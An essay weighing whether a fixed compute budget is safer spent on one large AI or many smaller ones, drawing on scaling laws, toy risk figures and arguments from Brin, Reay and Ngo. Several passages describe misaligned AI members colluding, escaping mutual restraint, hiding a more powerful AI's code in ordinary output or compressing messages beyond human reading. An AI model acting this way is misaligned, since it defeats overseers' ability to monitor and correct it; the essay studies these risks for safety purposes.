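# Safety in numbers: are many less capable AI systems safer than one highly capable one?

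## What is being compared

A developer with limited computing power can put it all into one large AI system or divide it among several smaller ones that share the work. Which choice is less likely to cause harm is a question in AI safety. Developers have mostly built single, massively capable models, which *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes as today's dominant product line. Some writers would divide the computing power instead, accepting some loss of intelligence for the sake of safety. Others doubt that this would be safer, because groups, including human ones, sometimes do things that their members would not do alone.

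### Compute, capability and misalignment

Developers use *compute*, or computing power, in two ways. In *training*, a computer program called a *model* learns from many examples by adjusting its *parameters*, the internal numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Running* the model, also called *inference*, covers everything it does afterwards, such as answering questions or writing software. Reducing the compute used for one can increase the compute needed for the other, so anyone comparing systems has to say which amount is held fixed.

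A system's *capability* is the range and difficulty of the tasks it can complete. It depends partly on how much compute the system uses when it runs, since a model given more compute can work through intermediate steps before it answers. The government-mandated survey *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science.

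A system is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject. Misalignment concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it is able to do, a distinction that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws between "propensities" and "capabilities". According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, people lose control of an AI only when it has both dangerous capabilities and dangerous propensities. Losing control here means that they can no longer correct the AI or shut it down.

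Dividing the compute among many systems makes each one less capable but doesn't by itself improve its aims. A small model can be as misaligned as a large one, with less power to act on its aims. That reduction in power might be enough to make it safe. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that a misaligned system can still be controllable if the safety measures around it are good enough. How good they must be depends on how capable the system is.

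### Three ways to divide a budget

*One large system* is a single AI that gets the whole budget. A *group* is several AIs that share the same budget, and each of them is a *member*. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes members from the modules of a single AI. A developer trains modules together on one objective, whereas each member of a collective is generally intelligent by itself and can change roles. A reader of the essay suggested a cruder test, which counts two sets of computers as two AIs if both would keep steering towards goals after every cable between them was cut. The same reader thought that many real designs would fall somewhere in between.

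The simplest way to divide a compute budget is to train several smaller models. Training compute grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compares groups of S language models with single larger ones, using two ways of equalising training compute. In the first, each member has 1/S of the large model's parameters and learns from the same text. In the second, each member has 1/√S of the parameters and learns from 1/√S of the text. The second method follows an earlier finding that the best model for a given amount of compute comes from increasing parameters and text roughly in step, which makes compute rise roughly with the square of the number of parameters.

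Suppose the large system has 100 billion parameters and learned from 2 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. Ten members could then look like this, with the large system's compute set at 1:

| | Parameters, each | Training text, each | Training compute, total | Running compute if all answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large system | 100 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 1 | 1 |
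| Ten members, same text | 10 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Ten members, less text | 32 billion | 0.63 trillion tokens | 1 | 3.2 |

The last column differs because the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and ten models of 32 billion parameters have 320 billion in total. If a developer fixes only the training compute, running the ten models therefore costs three times as much as running the single large one, unless some of the ten stay idle.

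Either way each member is weaker than the large system. The standard formula for the error of a language model, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also use, is

L(N, D) = E + aN^(−α) + bD^(−β)

where N is the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and E the error that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are positive constants that researchers fit to data. Shrink N or D and the error goes up. The group as a whole may win some of this back by pooling its members' predictions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, even found cases in which two models of 300 million parameters were a better use of compute than one of 600 million, though they were studying what to do when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

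A developer can instead spend the whole training budget on one model and divide only the running compute among *copies*, which are members that run the same trained model and so share its dispositions and faults. *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* explains why the computers that trained a model can run a great many copies of it at once. Running a model for one token takes a number of operations proportional to its parameters. Training takes about three times as many for each token of training text, and the amount of text also grows with the parameters, so the larger the model, the more copies those computers can run. In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Richard Ngo expects that developers will have strong incentives to run many copies, to get more useful work out of a model they have already trained.

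If the copies share a fixed computing budget, each has less time to think. This makes a copy worse at problems where longer thinking helps but makes little difference on the rest. Each copy also keeps everything the model learned in training, so an operator could restore the large system immediately by giving one copy the whole budget. A copy that gained control of the computers could do the same.

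The remaining method is to train different models for different jobs. Ngo's essay mentions a detailed version of this, *Comprehensive AI Services*, in which interlinked AIs with separate tasks together do what a general system would do. A specialist handles a narrower range of tasks than the large system, but because all its training goes into one job, it may do that job as well or better, as a chess program may beat a general-purpose model at chess. If the job is finding security holes in software, the specialist may be just as dangerous in that respect as the system it replaced. So only the first method is certain to produce less capable systems.

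Members can also be more or less alike. The reader who proposed cutting the cables listed nine degrees of similarity between AIs, from bit-for-bit identical to built on different designs. Similarity matters because of *common cause*, which is a shared origin, such as the same training data, that makes several members fail in the same way at once. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured part of this scale by taking partly trained models and training several copies of each separately to completion. By the formula they fitted, members that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than members trained entirely separately. The result comes from small models' predictions about text, so it is at most weak evidence about whether such members would also share their aims.

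*Collusion* is members of a group working together, secretly or openly, towards an end that the people who run them have not approved. *Conformity* is changing one's stated judgement or conduct to match the rest of the group. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to pursue a goal with little human oversight, and a *swarm* is a large number of agents that work at the same time and exchange messages.

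In a related distinction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms that an intellect far beyond the human might take. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on tasks that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that are beyond humans in practice, however long they take. In the guide's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. In these terms, training smaller models gives up quality in return for numbers, and running copies with limited computing power gives up speed. Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually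 bring about the others. If he is right, a group might not stay at the level where its developers left it.

### Three meanings of "safer"

A group of less capable AI systems might be safer than one highly capable system in three ways. There might be a lower chance that any one system does great harm, a lower chance that all the systems do great harm together, or fewer ordinary errors, such as wrong answers and botched jobs that have nothing to do with anyone's aims. The same group can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

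This example compares one large system with ten separately trained members of 32 billion parameters each, as in the last row of the table above. The numbers that follow are invented. Every system, large or small, has a 10% chance of being misaligned, independently of the others. A misaligned large system succeeds in doing great harm 50% of the time, and a misaligned member, being weaker, succeeds 10% of the time. The large system gets 2% of its routine jobs wrong, and each member gets 5% wrong.

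| | One large system | Ten members | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system does great harm by itself | 5% | 9.6% | One large system |
| All systems do great harm together | 5% | At most 1 in 10 billion | The group |
| Ordinary errors, one member per job | 2% | 5% | One large system |
| Ordinary errors, three members vote on each job | 2% | 0.7% | The group |

Each member has a 1% chance of doing great harm (10% times 10%), compared with 5% for the large system. But with ten members, the chance that at least one does great harm is 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10). All ten can do harm together only if all ten are misaligned, which has a one in ten billion chance. A single member does worse than the large system on routine jobs, but if three members vote, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are, which happens 0.7% of the time. Running three members takes about as much compute as running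 the large system.

All of these results are sensitive to the example's assumptions. If a misaligned member succeeded one time in fifty, the figure in the first row would be about 2%, and the group would be safer than the single system on that measure. If the ten were copies, either all or none would be misaligned. The chance that all are misaligned would go back up to 10%, and voting would help much less because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The example also assumes that members neither hinder nor help one another. A toy model in *“Redundant” AI alignment* includes a case in which the other AIs cooperate perfectly to shut down an errant one, which then escapes only if it is at least as capable as all of them combined. No single member among ten equals would be that capable, so the figure in the first row would fall to zero. Collusion would increase the risk, since three or four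 misaligned members might do together what none could do alone.

In the discussion under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo similarly says that a developer may be confident that one AI system is not working against its makers, but lack that confidence about 1,000 copies of it working together.

Writers also call a system safer when it has less of some worrying property. Ngo, asked what he meant by "safer" in *AGIs as collectives*, answered that the main arguments for danger rest on properties such as agency (roughly, the pursuit of goals), unbounded aims and the ability to self-improve, so a system with less of them is safer. His questioner objected that if only a few very specific designs are safe, and some of those may be highly agentic, then making a system slightly less agentic does not make it safer. The three meanings above avoid this dispute because they refer to outcomes,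 although they don't make those outcomes easier to predict.

### Fixed compute and equal output

The comparison is between one large system and a group of smaller ones that uses the same total compute. The group may well get less done, and some of its safety may come from being weaker. How much less it gets done is a separate question.

Ngo's essay instead compares a collective with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole collective. Because their capabilities are equal, the collective is no safer through being weaker, and only differences of form remain. Its members have to share information in a common language, which people might be able to read. Retraining them towards new goals could be harder, because it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for a joint result. Their differing aims may make the collective less single-minded, although competition between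 them might also push it towards dangerous conduct. If both are trained the same way, Ngo finds it much less clear which to prefer.

An answer for systems with equal training budgets does not carry over to systems with equal output. Suppose the ten members in the example do only a third of the large system's work, so that thirty are needed to match it. The chance that at least one member does great harm by itself then rises from 9.6% to 26%, and the training cost triples. If a developer divides the budget for safety and later adds members to restore the output, the original safety comparison no longer applies.

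## The argument for dividing the compute

The case for dividing the compute begins with the fact that a misaligned AI can do great harm only if it has the power to. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point especially plainly. One remedy it lists is to have many AI systems, none too powerful, so that they check one another as people in a society do.

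Spreading power out usually has a drawback. A democracy decides more slowly than a dictator, and a computer network with spare machines needs more hardware. A developer who divides a fixed amount of compute among many AI systems gives up some intelligence. OpenAI trained a new model to create GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, rather than running many copies of the older GPT-3 together. Suppose that GPT-4 is more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3. If the ten copies can do a particular job, a developer gains some safety by using them. If only GPT-4 can do it, the developer has to either accept the extra danger or leave the job undone.

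### Four premises

The argument that a group is safer than one large system needs four premises:

1. Each member is less able to do great harm than the large system would be.
2. The members have different faults, so they don't all go wrong together.
3. When one member goes wrong, the others notice and stop it.
4. Being in a group doesn't make the members behave worse than they would alone.

If all four are true, a misaligned member is weak, most of the others do not share its aims, and they stop it before it does much damage. Great harm then requires several members to be misaligned in compatible ways at the same time, which is less likely than a single large system being misaligned. The group is therefore less likely to do great harm, though it may also do less useful work.

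If each member is instead as dangerous as the large system, as a specialist in finding security holes might be, there are ten possible sources of disaster rather than one, and safety depends entirely on the members catching one another. Members that are weak alone can also be strong as a group. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes how artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do any task that humans routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. By dividing the work, the agents would get around the limits of any one of them, such as how much text it can take in at once or which tools it can use. Richard Ngo makes a similar point in *AGIs as collectives* by taking the chimpanzees' point of view. Millions of humans were able to take over the world by learning from one another, though no single human was clever enough to do it alone.

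If the members share a fault, as copies do, those that should stop a misbehaving member have the same aims as it does. The group is much like one misaligned system in separate pieces. Its only remaining advantage is that the pieces have to communicate, which slows them down and gives people messages to inspect. Shared faults also limit what voting can achieve. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) applies a method that computer networks use to reach agreement when some machines are faulty or dishonest. AI modules vote on what to do, so that no single errant or deceptive module can easily steer the system. A module with a better view of the situation can have a heavier vote, as radar might over a camera in fog.

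If the members don't stop one another, the group's only safety advantage is that each member is weak, and having more members makes it less safe, as in the earlier example of ten members. The members may also restrain one another only partly. *“Redundant” AI alignment* includes a case in which cooperation is inefficient, so the combined strength of M equal AIs grows as M^(1−c), where c measures the inefficiency. Nine members that cooperate perfectly (c = 0) are nine times as strong as one. At c = 0.5 they are only three times as strong, so a rogue member that had become four times as capable as each of the others could escape them.

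The argument is weakened most if being in a group makes the members worse, because its other premises may then fail too. A fault could spread from one member to the rest through conformity, and members that should report it might keep quiet or join in. A developer who had tested each member alone would then have underestimated the danger.

Judging the argument therefore requires separate estimates of how much dividing the compute reduces capability, how much it improves safety if the members' faults are independent, how likely the members are to restrain one another, and how likely the group is to corrupt them. Most writers who favour many AIs rely heavily on one or two of the premises and say little about the others.

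### Rivals of equal strength

The idea that AIs might restrain one another is decades old. A post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with future technologies, traces it to *Mind Children*, a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. In an essay from around 2017, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, the science-fiction writer David Brin calls it *reciprocal accountability*.

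Brin argues that priests and philosophers have urged people to behave well for thousands of years without much effect on the worst of them. He expects no more from ethical rules built into machines, because a clever enough machine will interpret the rules to suit itself. In his view, humans have restrained abuses of power, though imperfectly, by keeping society open enough for people to confront the abusers. His examples are constitutional checks and balances and competition between companies. He concludes that people who fear one AI will grow too clever to control should give it rivals that are "just as smart" and have an interest in stopping any one AI from dominating.

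Brin says the AIs must be independent of one another and roughly equal, and must have incentives to hold one another to account. He admits this would be difficult to arrange, but says people have experience of it from markets, democracy, science, courts and sports. He also expects rival AIs to want human allies, since people would still have resources that could tip the balance between them. People would fall for some of the AIs' tricks, and other AIs would have to warn them.

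Brin's rival AIs are as intelligent as the AI they restrain, so he isn't trading intelligence for safety. He drops the premise that each member is weaker and relies almost entirely on mutual restraint. A developer who divides a fixed budget can easily make the members roughly equal by giving each the same share. Making them independent is harder. Brin imagines AIs competing in an open society, but ten systems built and owned by one company, with the same training data and staff, have many possible common causes of failure.

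Developers would also need to design the AIs' incentives. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use, includes a proposal called *coup-proofing*, in which some AIs act as watchdogs over others that do the work. A watchdog is rewarded for convincing evidence that a worker or another watchdog attempted something unacceptable, and penalized for an unjustified report. Developers could also train the systems to have unrelated goals and set them up so that many would have to coordinate to do serious harm. The approach works only if developers can model what the AIs respond to and predict whether they will collude. *Safety Cases* rates it as strong on practicality but only moderate on the greatest assurance it could provide. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler is more optimistic that using many diverse AIs would make collusion hard.

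The futurist Michael Anissimov, quoted in the Foresight Institute's post, objects to Brin that an AI might not care about being invited to join a civilised society. Humans respond to such invitations because they evolved in social groups over millions of years, and an AI would not have the same motives unless someone built them in. The post concedes this but replies that the argument doesn't depend on gratitude, because belonging to a civilisation brings such large advantages that a rational AI would have no choice but to join. This reply is convincing only while no AI can do better by taking what it wants. An AI strong enough to defeat all the others would gain little from obeying the rules, so even Brin's version depends on keeping every member well short of that strength, which dividing the compute helps to do.

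Sam Altman gave a shorter version when he and others founded OpenAI in 2015. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked him whether freely available AI would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way than that there would be a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. His answer assumes that most of the AIs, or the people directing them, are good, and that the bad ones don't have a decisive lead.

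### One guardian or many

Some advocates of many AIs describe a choice between two futures that might be safe. In the *singleton* future, trustworthy people build a single, extremely powerful AI before anyone else does, and safety comes from building it well. In the *plural* future, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from checks and balances and from a decentralised society's ability to recover from failures. These advocates accept that the plural future would bring accidents and deliberate misuse. They still prefer it because giving one person or government too much power led to some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, whereas the fear of a runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want a singleton.

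The historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because it comes mostly from systems that lasted. Most markets and ecosystems that exist today have reached some kind of balance, and those that didn't have collapsed or changed into something else. It doesn't follow that a new collection of powerful AIs would reach a balance, or that humans would have a place in it. Increasing the number of dangerous systems can also increase the danger, as it would if many countries had their own nuclear and biological weapons.

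The contrast is also mainly about who controls AI. A single company could run a thousand small systems, which would leave power as concentrated as before, and a hundred companies could each build one large system. The historical case against concentrated power therefore applies to a developer's choice only if dividing the compute also divides control over it.

### Eggs and baskets

In a series of articles on the forum LessWrong in 2018, Douglas Reay asked when it is right to rely on a single AI. *Don't put all your eggs in one basket* begins with a person who has to carry 50 eggs to a kitchen, either in one slow trip with a big basket or in five quick trips with ten eggs each. If the cook needs 30 eggs, the carrier can drop two small baskets and still deliver enough. If the cook needs all 50, dropping any basket means failure, so the big basket is better whenever its chance of arriving safely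 exceeds the chance that all five small ones do.

Reay gives no probabilities, but some invented ones show how much the result depends on the number of eggs the cook needs. Suppose the slow walker drops the big basket 10% of the time and the runner drops each of the five small baskets 20% of the time. When the cook needs 30 eggs, the runner succeeds 94% of the time and the walker 90%. When the cook needs all 50, the runner succeeds only 33% of the time. For the second case, Reay suggests keeping more hens. With 60 eggs in six baskets, the runner can drop one and still deliver 50, which raises the chance of success to 66%, still short of the walker's 90%.

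A group of AIs may be able to survive one member going wrong, or any misaligned member may be able to cause a catastrophe by itself. Making the members weaker and having them restrain one another are two ways to move from the second case to the first.

Reay then imagines a developer with several AI designs. Each of them, once released onto the internet with some initial resources, might improve itself until it controlled the world. A careless rival will release its own AI in a year. The developer can release only the most promising design, or release several and try to shape their surroundings so that a friendly one, or a friendly group, comes out on top. Reay holds that the single candidate is the better choice under four assumptions:

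1. The other AIs can successfully oppose a rogue AI only if it is no more than slightly more intelligent than the smartest of them.
2. Beyond some threshold, an AI improves itself faster than outsiders can notice and analyse the changes, so the first to break ranks wins.
3. Before that threshold, if most of the AIs are friendly and some are already smarter than humans, people might benefit from asking them to vote on which one should be in charge.
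4. The risk of releasing less promising candidates outweighs that benefit.

If all of these assumptions hold, the developer should wait as long as possible, use the time to make the best candidate more reliable, and release only that one. Reay, however, aims to find changes to the AIs or their environment that would make at least one assumption false. One such change is to divide a compute budget equally, so that no member starts with a lead. Weaker members may also be further from the threshold at which their progress becomes too fast to follow. The fourth assumption is harder to make false. If the members have different designs, the developer has to include some that it trusts less than its best one. If they all have the best design, this problem disappears, but they are more likely to share its faults.

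The benefit in the third assumption comes from honest advice. An AI in charge of the world might need values that are almost exactly right, but an adviser only has to say truthfully what the world would look like under each candidate. Reay therefore proposes releasing several AIs that each have a better than even chance of becoming honest and competent advisers, and listening to the majority. If five advisers are each 60% likely to be honest, there is a 68% chance that most of them are, but this gain depends on their being independent and would disappear if they shared a fault.

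The rest of the series is about how the AIs might police one another. In *Defect or Cooperate*, Reay considers a *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips and doesn't care whether humans survive. If the risk of punishment is high enough, it still does best by cooperating with other AIs until it is sure of escaping the Earth's gravity. The threat of punishment would therefore delay the danger from such an AI without removing it. *Environments for killing AIs* describes the punishment, in which the other AIs join forces against one that breaks an agreement to improve slowly. Reay accepts that killing a rogue AI may be impossible in today's computing environment and proposes changing that environment.

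Reay doesn't claim that dividing the compute is always worth the lost capability. *Optimum number of single points of failure* concerns parts, such as a bolt in a bridge, whose failure alone would bring down the whole structure. Eliminating some single points of failure costs more than it is worth, so the best number isn't always zero. One large AI is also a single point of failure, and eliminating it by dividing the compute loses capability.

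### Keeping the parts of a collective separate

In *AGIs as collectives* (May 2020), Ngo mentioned a similar choice, between training individual AIs to be more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. He also warned that members of a collective who could exchange unlimited data wouldn't need a common language that people might read. Slowing the exchange may not solve this. A reader replied that AIs with limited bandwidth would compress their messages until they looked like random noise to anyone who couldn't decompress them.

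In a follow-up that September, Ngo gave one reason why collectives might be safer, which is that a developer can limit how much of a collective works on each task. It is easy to use fewer members of a collective, but hard to remove half of a neural network and leave a working AI that is half as capable. Ngo argued that the tasks that need the most intelligence often need the least contact with the world. An AI can look for new scientific theories in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment, and send out only short texts. Administering a website takes constant internet access but not exceptional intelligence.

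To produce energy, for example, the whole collective would work out the physics in near-total isolation. Smaller subsets, in closer contact with people, would design the power plants, and still smaller ones would run them. A few members might run a plant almost as well as the whole collective, but they would be far less able to do anything else.

Ngo acknowledges a weakness in the plan. The full collective might design a plant with a hidden security flaw and share the blueprint with every member. One subset could then reproduce the design on request, and another could exploit the flaw once it was running the plant. He suggests taking the subsets from a version of the collective that hasn't yet thought about such flaws, keeping detailed information about human society from the full collective, and shutting down each subset before it can report back. Even then, a member might carry away other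 things the collective had worked out, such as the code for a more powerful AI, and hide them in ordinary-looking output. Competing companies would also be tempted to use slightly larger subsets than was safe. Ngo offers the scheme as an extra layer of security, not as a main solution.

The scheme depends almost entirely on each working part being too weak to do great harm, and on people keeping the parts separate. It could work even if the parts were copies of one another, because they don't need to have different faults or police one another.

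### A disagreement along political lines

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford centre that studied risks to humanity's future, wrote in an online comment that he and his colleagues disagreed about whether being in a group would make good AIs behave badly or bad ones behave well. He was replying to a reader of his *The Evil AI Overlord List* (2012), which gave joking advice to an AI bent on destroying humanity. In about 2014 the reader had proposed, as a more interesting story, an "ecology" of superintelligent AIs with conflicting goals that had agreed to live by shared rules. Armstrong added that the researchers' answers matched their opinions on free markets and competition, so the disagreement was probably not informative.

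Both sides had a reasonable argument. Competition can discourage misconduct, since others may refuse to deal with an AI that cheats, but it can also favour misconduct if AIs that cheat outcompete those that don't and developers keep copying the winners. Both effects could occur in the same group, so we can't tell which would be larger from a general view of competition.

The reader answered that power can be divided without competition. Some ruthless people cooperate, he wrote, because fighting others of equal strength would probably ruin or kill them, but any of them would become a tyrant if given absolute power. On this view, a group restrains its bad members by making misconduct too risky, without making them any less bad, and the restraint lasts only as long as none of them gains a decisive lead.

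## Estimating how much capability is lost

The first premise, that each member is less able to do great harm, depends on how much capability a member loses when it is trained with less compute. Researchers estimate this using *scaling laws*, formulas that relate a model's errors to its parameters, training text and compute, and that are fitted to many training runs. The formula for L(N, D) given earlier is one of them.

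### A tenth of the training compute

L measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the error is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and L is the average over many tokens. No model can get L below E, so only the rest of the error, L − E, is *reducible*.

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, most with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They used the results to design a larger model, Chinchilla, and estimated the exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

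Training compute C is proportional to N × D. For a fixed C, the best mix of parameters and text is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer reduces the error, which happens when αaN^(−α) = βbD^(−β). At that mix, the reducible error is proportional to C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ / (α + β) = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives the same exponent, 0.154. A model trained with a tenth of the compute therefore has about 1.4 times as much reducible error (10^0.154).

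The 2022 exponents are now mainly of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of each dot in a published chart, and found that the formula fitted them badly. One reason was that Hoffmann's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts the text term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as the original authors confirmed. The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so γ is 0.178, and a tenth of the compute means about 1.5 times the reducible error.

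The refitted formula gives these results for the example used earlier, in which a developer trains either one model of 100 billion parameters or ten smaller ones:

| | Reducible error | Compared with the large system | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large system | 0.138 | 1 | 1.955 |
| One of ten members, less text (32 billion parameters) | 0.208 | 1.5 times | 2.025 |
| One of ten members, same text (10 billion parameters) | 0.226 | 1.6 times | 2.044 |

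The members with less text do slightly better because their parameters and text stay in proportion, though they cost more to run.

These figures are rough, since a model of 100 billion parameters is well outside the range that Hoffmann and colleagues mostly studied. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) examined four published sets of training runs and extended the fitted formulas to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Formulas that fitted the existing data equally well gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given error that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Long extrapolations can also succeed, as when OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's error on a collection of the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A developer thinking of dividing a budget can find out more easily by training one small member and testing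 it.

### From prediction error to lost tasks

In the table, a member's total error is less than 5% higher than the large system's. Differences this small are normal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the exponents for language models are so low that even many times more compute may reduce the error only modestly. But the difference in what the models can do may be much larger.

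One reason is that L is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. Models of every size can complete a common phrase. If the extra error falls mainly on the few tokens that depend on a rare fact or difficult reasoning, a small rise in the average may mean the member often gets those tokens wrong.

The other reason is that long tasks require many steps to go right. Suppose the large system gets 1% of steps wrong, a member gets 1.5% wrong, and any wrong step ruins the task.

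| Steps in the task | Large system succeeds | One member succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 86% |
| 100 | 37% | 22% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |

The member is nearly as good at short tasks but completes less than a quarter as many of the longest ones. These numbers are invented, and mistakes per step may not rise in proportion to prediction error. Real systems also correct some of their mistakes. Still, the example shows how a model can seem almost as good as another in conversation but be far worse at a week-long task.

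It also supports the first premise. Breaking into a well-defended computer network is a long task too, so a member that fails at long tasks is less dangerous. The developer can't make a member less dangerous in this way without also making it less useful, at least as long as the member works alone.

### Copies with less time to think

Copies of one fully trained model lose only time to think. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests how much this matters, using four models and questions that require combining several facts. It compares one agent that can use a fixed number of thinking tokens with teams of agents, all running the same model, that must share that number among them.

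| Average share of correct answers | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Team that takes the steps in turn | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Team that debates | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Team that answers separately, with a judge choosing | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

In the first row, cutting one agent's allowance from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 lowers the share of questions it answers correctly only from 42.6% to 41.8%. Accuracy falls sharply only with the next cut, to 100 tokens. So if a developer divides a generous budget among ten copies, each copy may remain almost as capable as the original at work of this kind. Each may also remain almost as dangerous, in which case the first premise fails. Questions with short factual answers probably understate the loss, since a model can use much more thinking on harder problems.

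### Winning capability back by working together

The other rows of the table show how the teams did with the same total token allowance. Once the agents had enough tokens to reason usefully, the single agent was either the best or indistinguishable from the best. With 10,000 tokens, most of the gap had closed.

Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory, the *data processing inequality*. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that members of a team pass to one another. The members write M from C, so M can't contain more information about Y than C does:

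I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is the amount of information one thing gives about another. A single agent could always write the same messages to itself and answer from them, so the best possible single agent does at least as well as the team. Real agents do worse than the best possible one because they overlook or misread some of the material they are given. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the material with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that took the steps in turn, but when they replaced 70%, the team did clearly better.

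The team also solved some questions that the single agent did not. Of 1,175 questions put to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with 1,000 thinking tokens, 265 were solved by both designs, 124 by only the single agent, 72 by only the team, and 714 by neither. The team considered about twice as many candidates, such as people and places, which led it to some answers that the single agent missed but also made it lose track of others.

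Teams can do much better when the work divides naturally. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the four team designs, members worked separately, answered to a coordinator, talked to one another, or used a mixture of the last two. The table gives the change in score compared with a single agent running the same model.

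| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Searching the web for information | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning how to make objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, a single agent researched one thing at a time and didn't cover enough. Several agents could research different aspects at once, and with a coordinator they raised the score from 35% to 63%. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every member could already see the inventory. Only the third member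 did anything necessary, and the messages used up tokens that the agents needed for reasoning.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. This is mildly encouraging for a developer who trains small members, since weak models have more to gain from working together. But the 45% figure is approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains little more than a third of the variation in results. The researchers also matched the number of rounds in which the agents could act, not the number of tokens they used, so extra computing may account for some of the teams' gains.

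Both studies compare one agent with several agents running the same model. A developer who wants to divide a training budget needs to compare one large model with ten small ones that together cost as much to train. If each small model performs much worse than the large one, an 81% gain from using several agents might close the gap on some tasks, but a 39% loss would widen it on others.

The models in both studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may cooperate better. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI that models trained to reason on their own had worked badly when they received messages from other agents. OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Teams of these models may lose less capability to coordination than the teams in the two studies.

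### How fast the returns fall

If ten members can't match the large system, the developer might divide the work among more of them. In an October 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, the technologist Ramez Naam argues that the returns from doing so fall very steeply. He says that adding agents gets a batch of separate problems finished sooner but helps much less with solving harder problems.

Naam distinguishes several rates at which returns can fall as agents are added. If output grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5, doubling the output takes four times as many agents, and if the power is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many. With *logarithmic* returns, every tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount, so if going from one agent to ten adds five points to a test score, going from ten to 100 adds another five. Naam judges that the clearest evidence from larger teams shows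 logarithmic returns or worse. Forecasts of runaway AI progress rely on much higher returns. In one that he cites, twice as many AI researchers produce twice as many papers, and in another, software improves 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and expects to revise his view as more arrives.

If a developer has a fixed training budget, splitting it among more members makes each one weaker. Under the refitted scaling law, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 1.5 times the reducible error of one trained with all of it, and a model trained with a hundredth has about 2.3 times. If Naam is right about returns, going from ten members to 100 makes each one much worse, and the extra members add little. A few fairly large members would then keep more of the original capability than many tiny ones.

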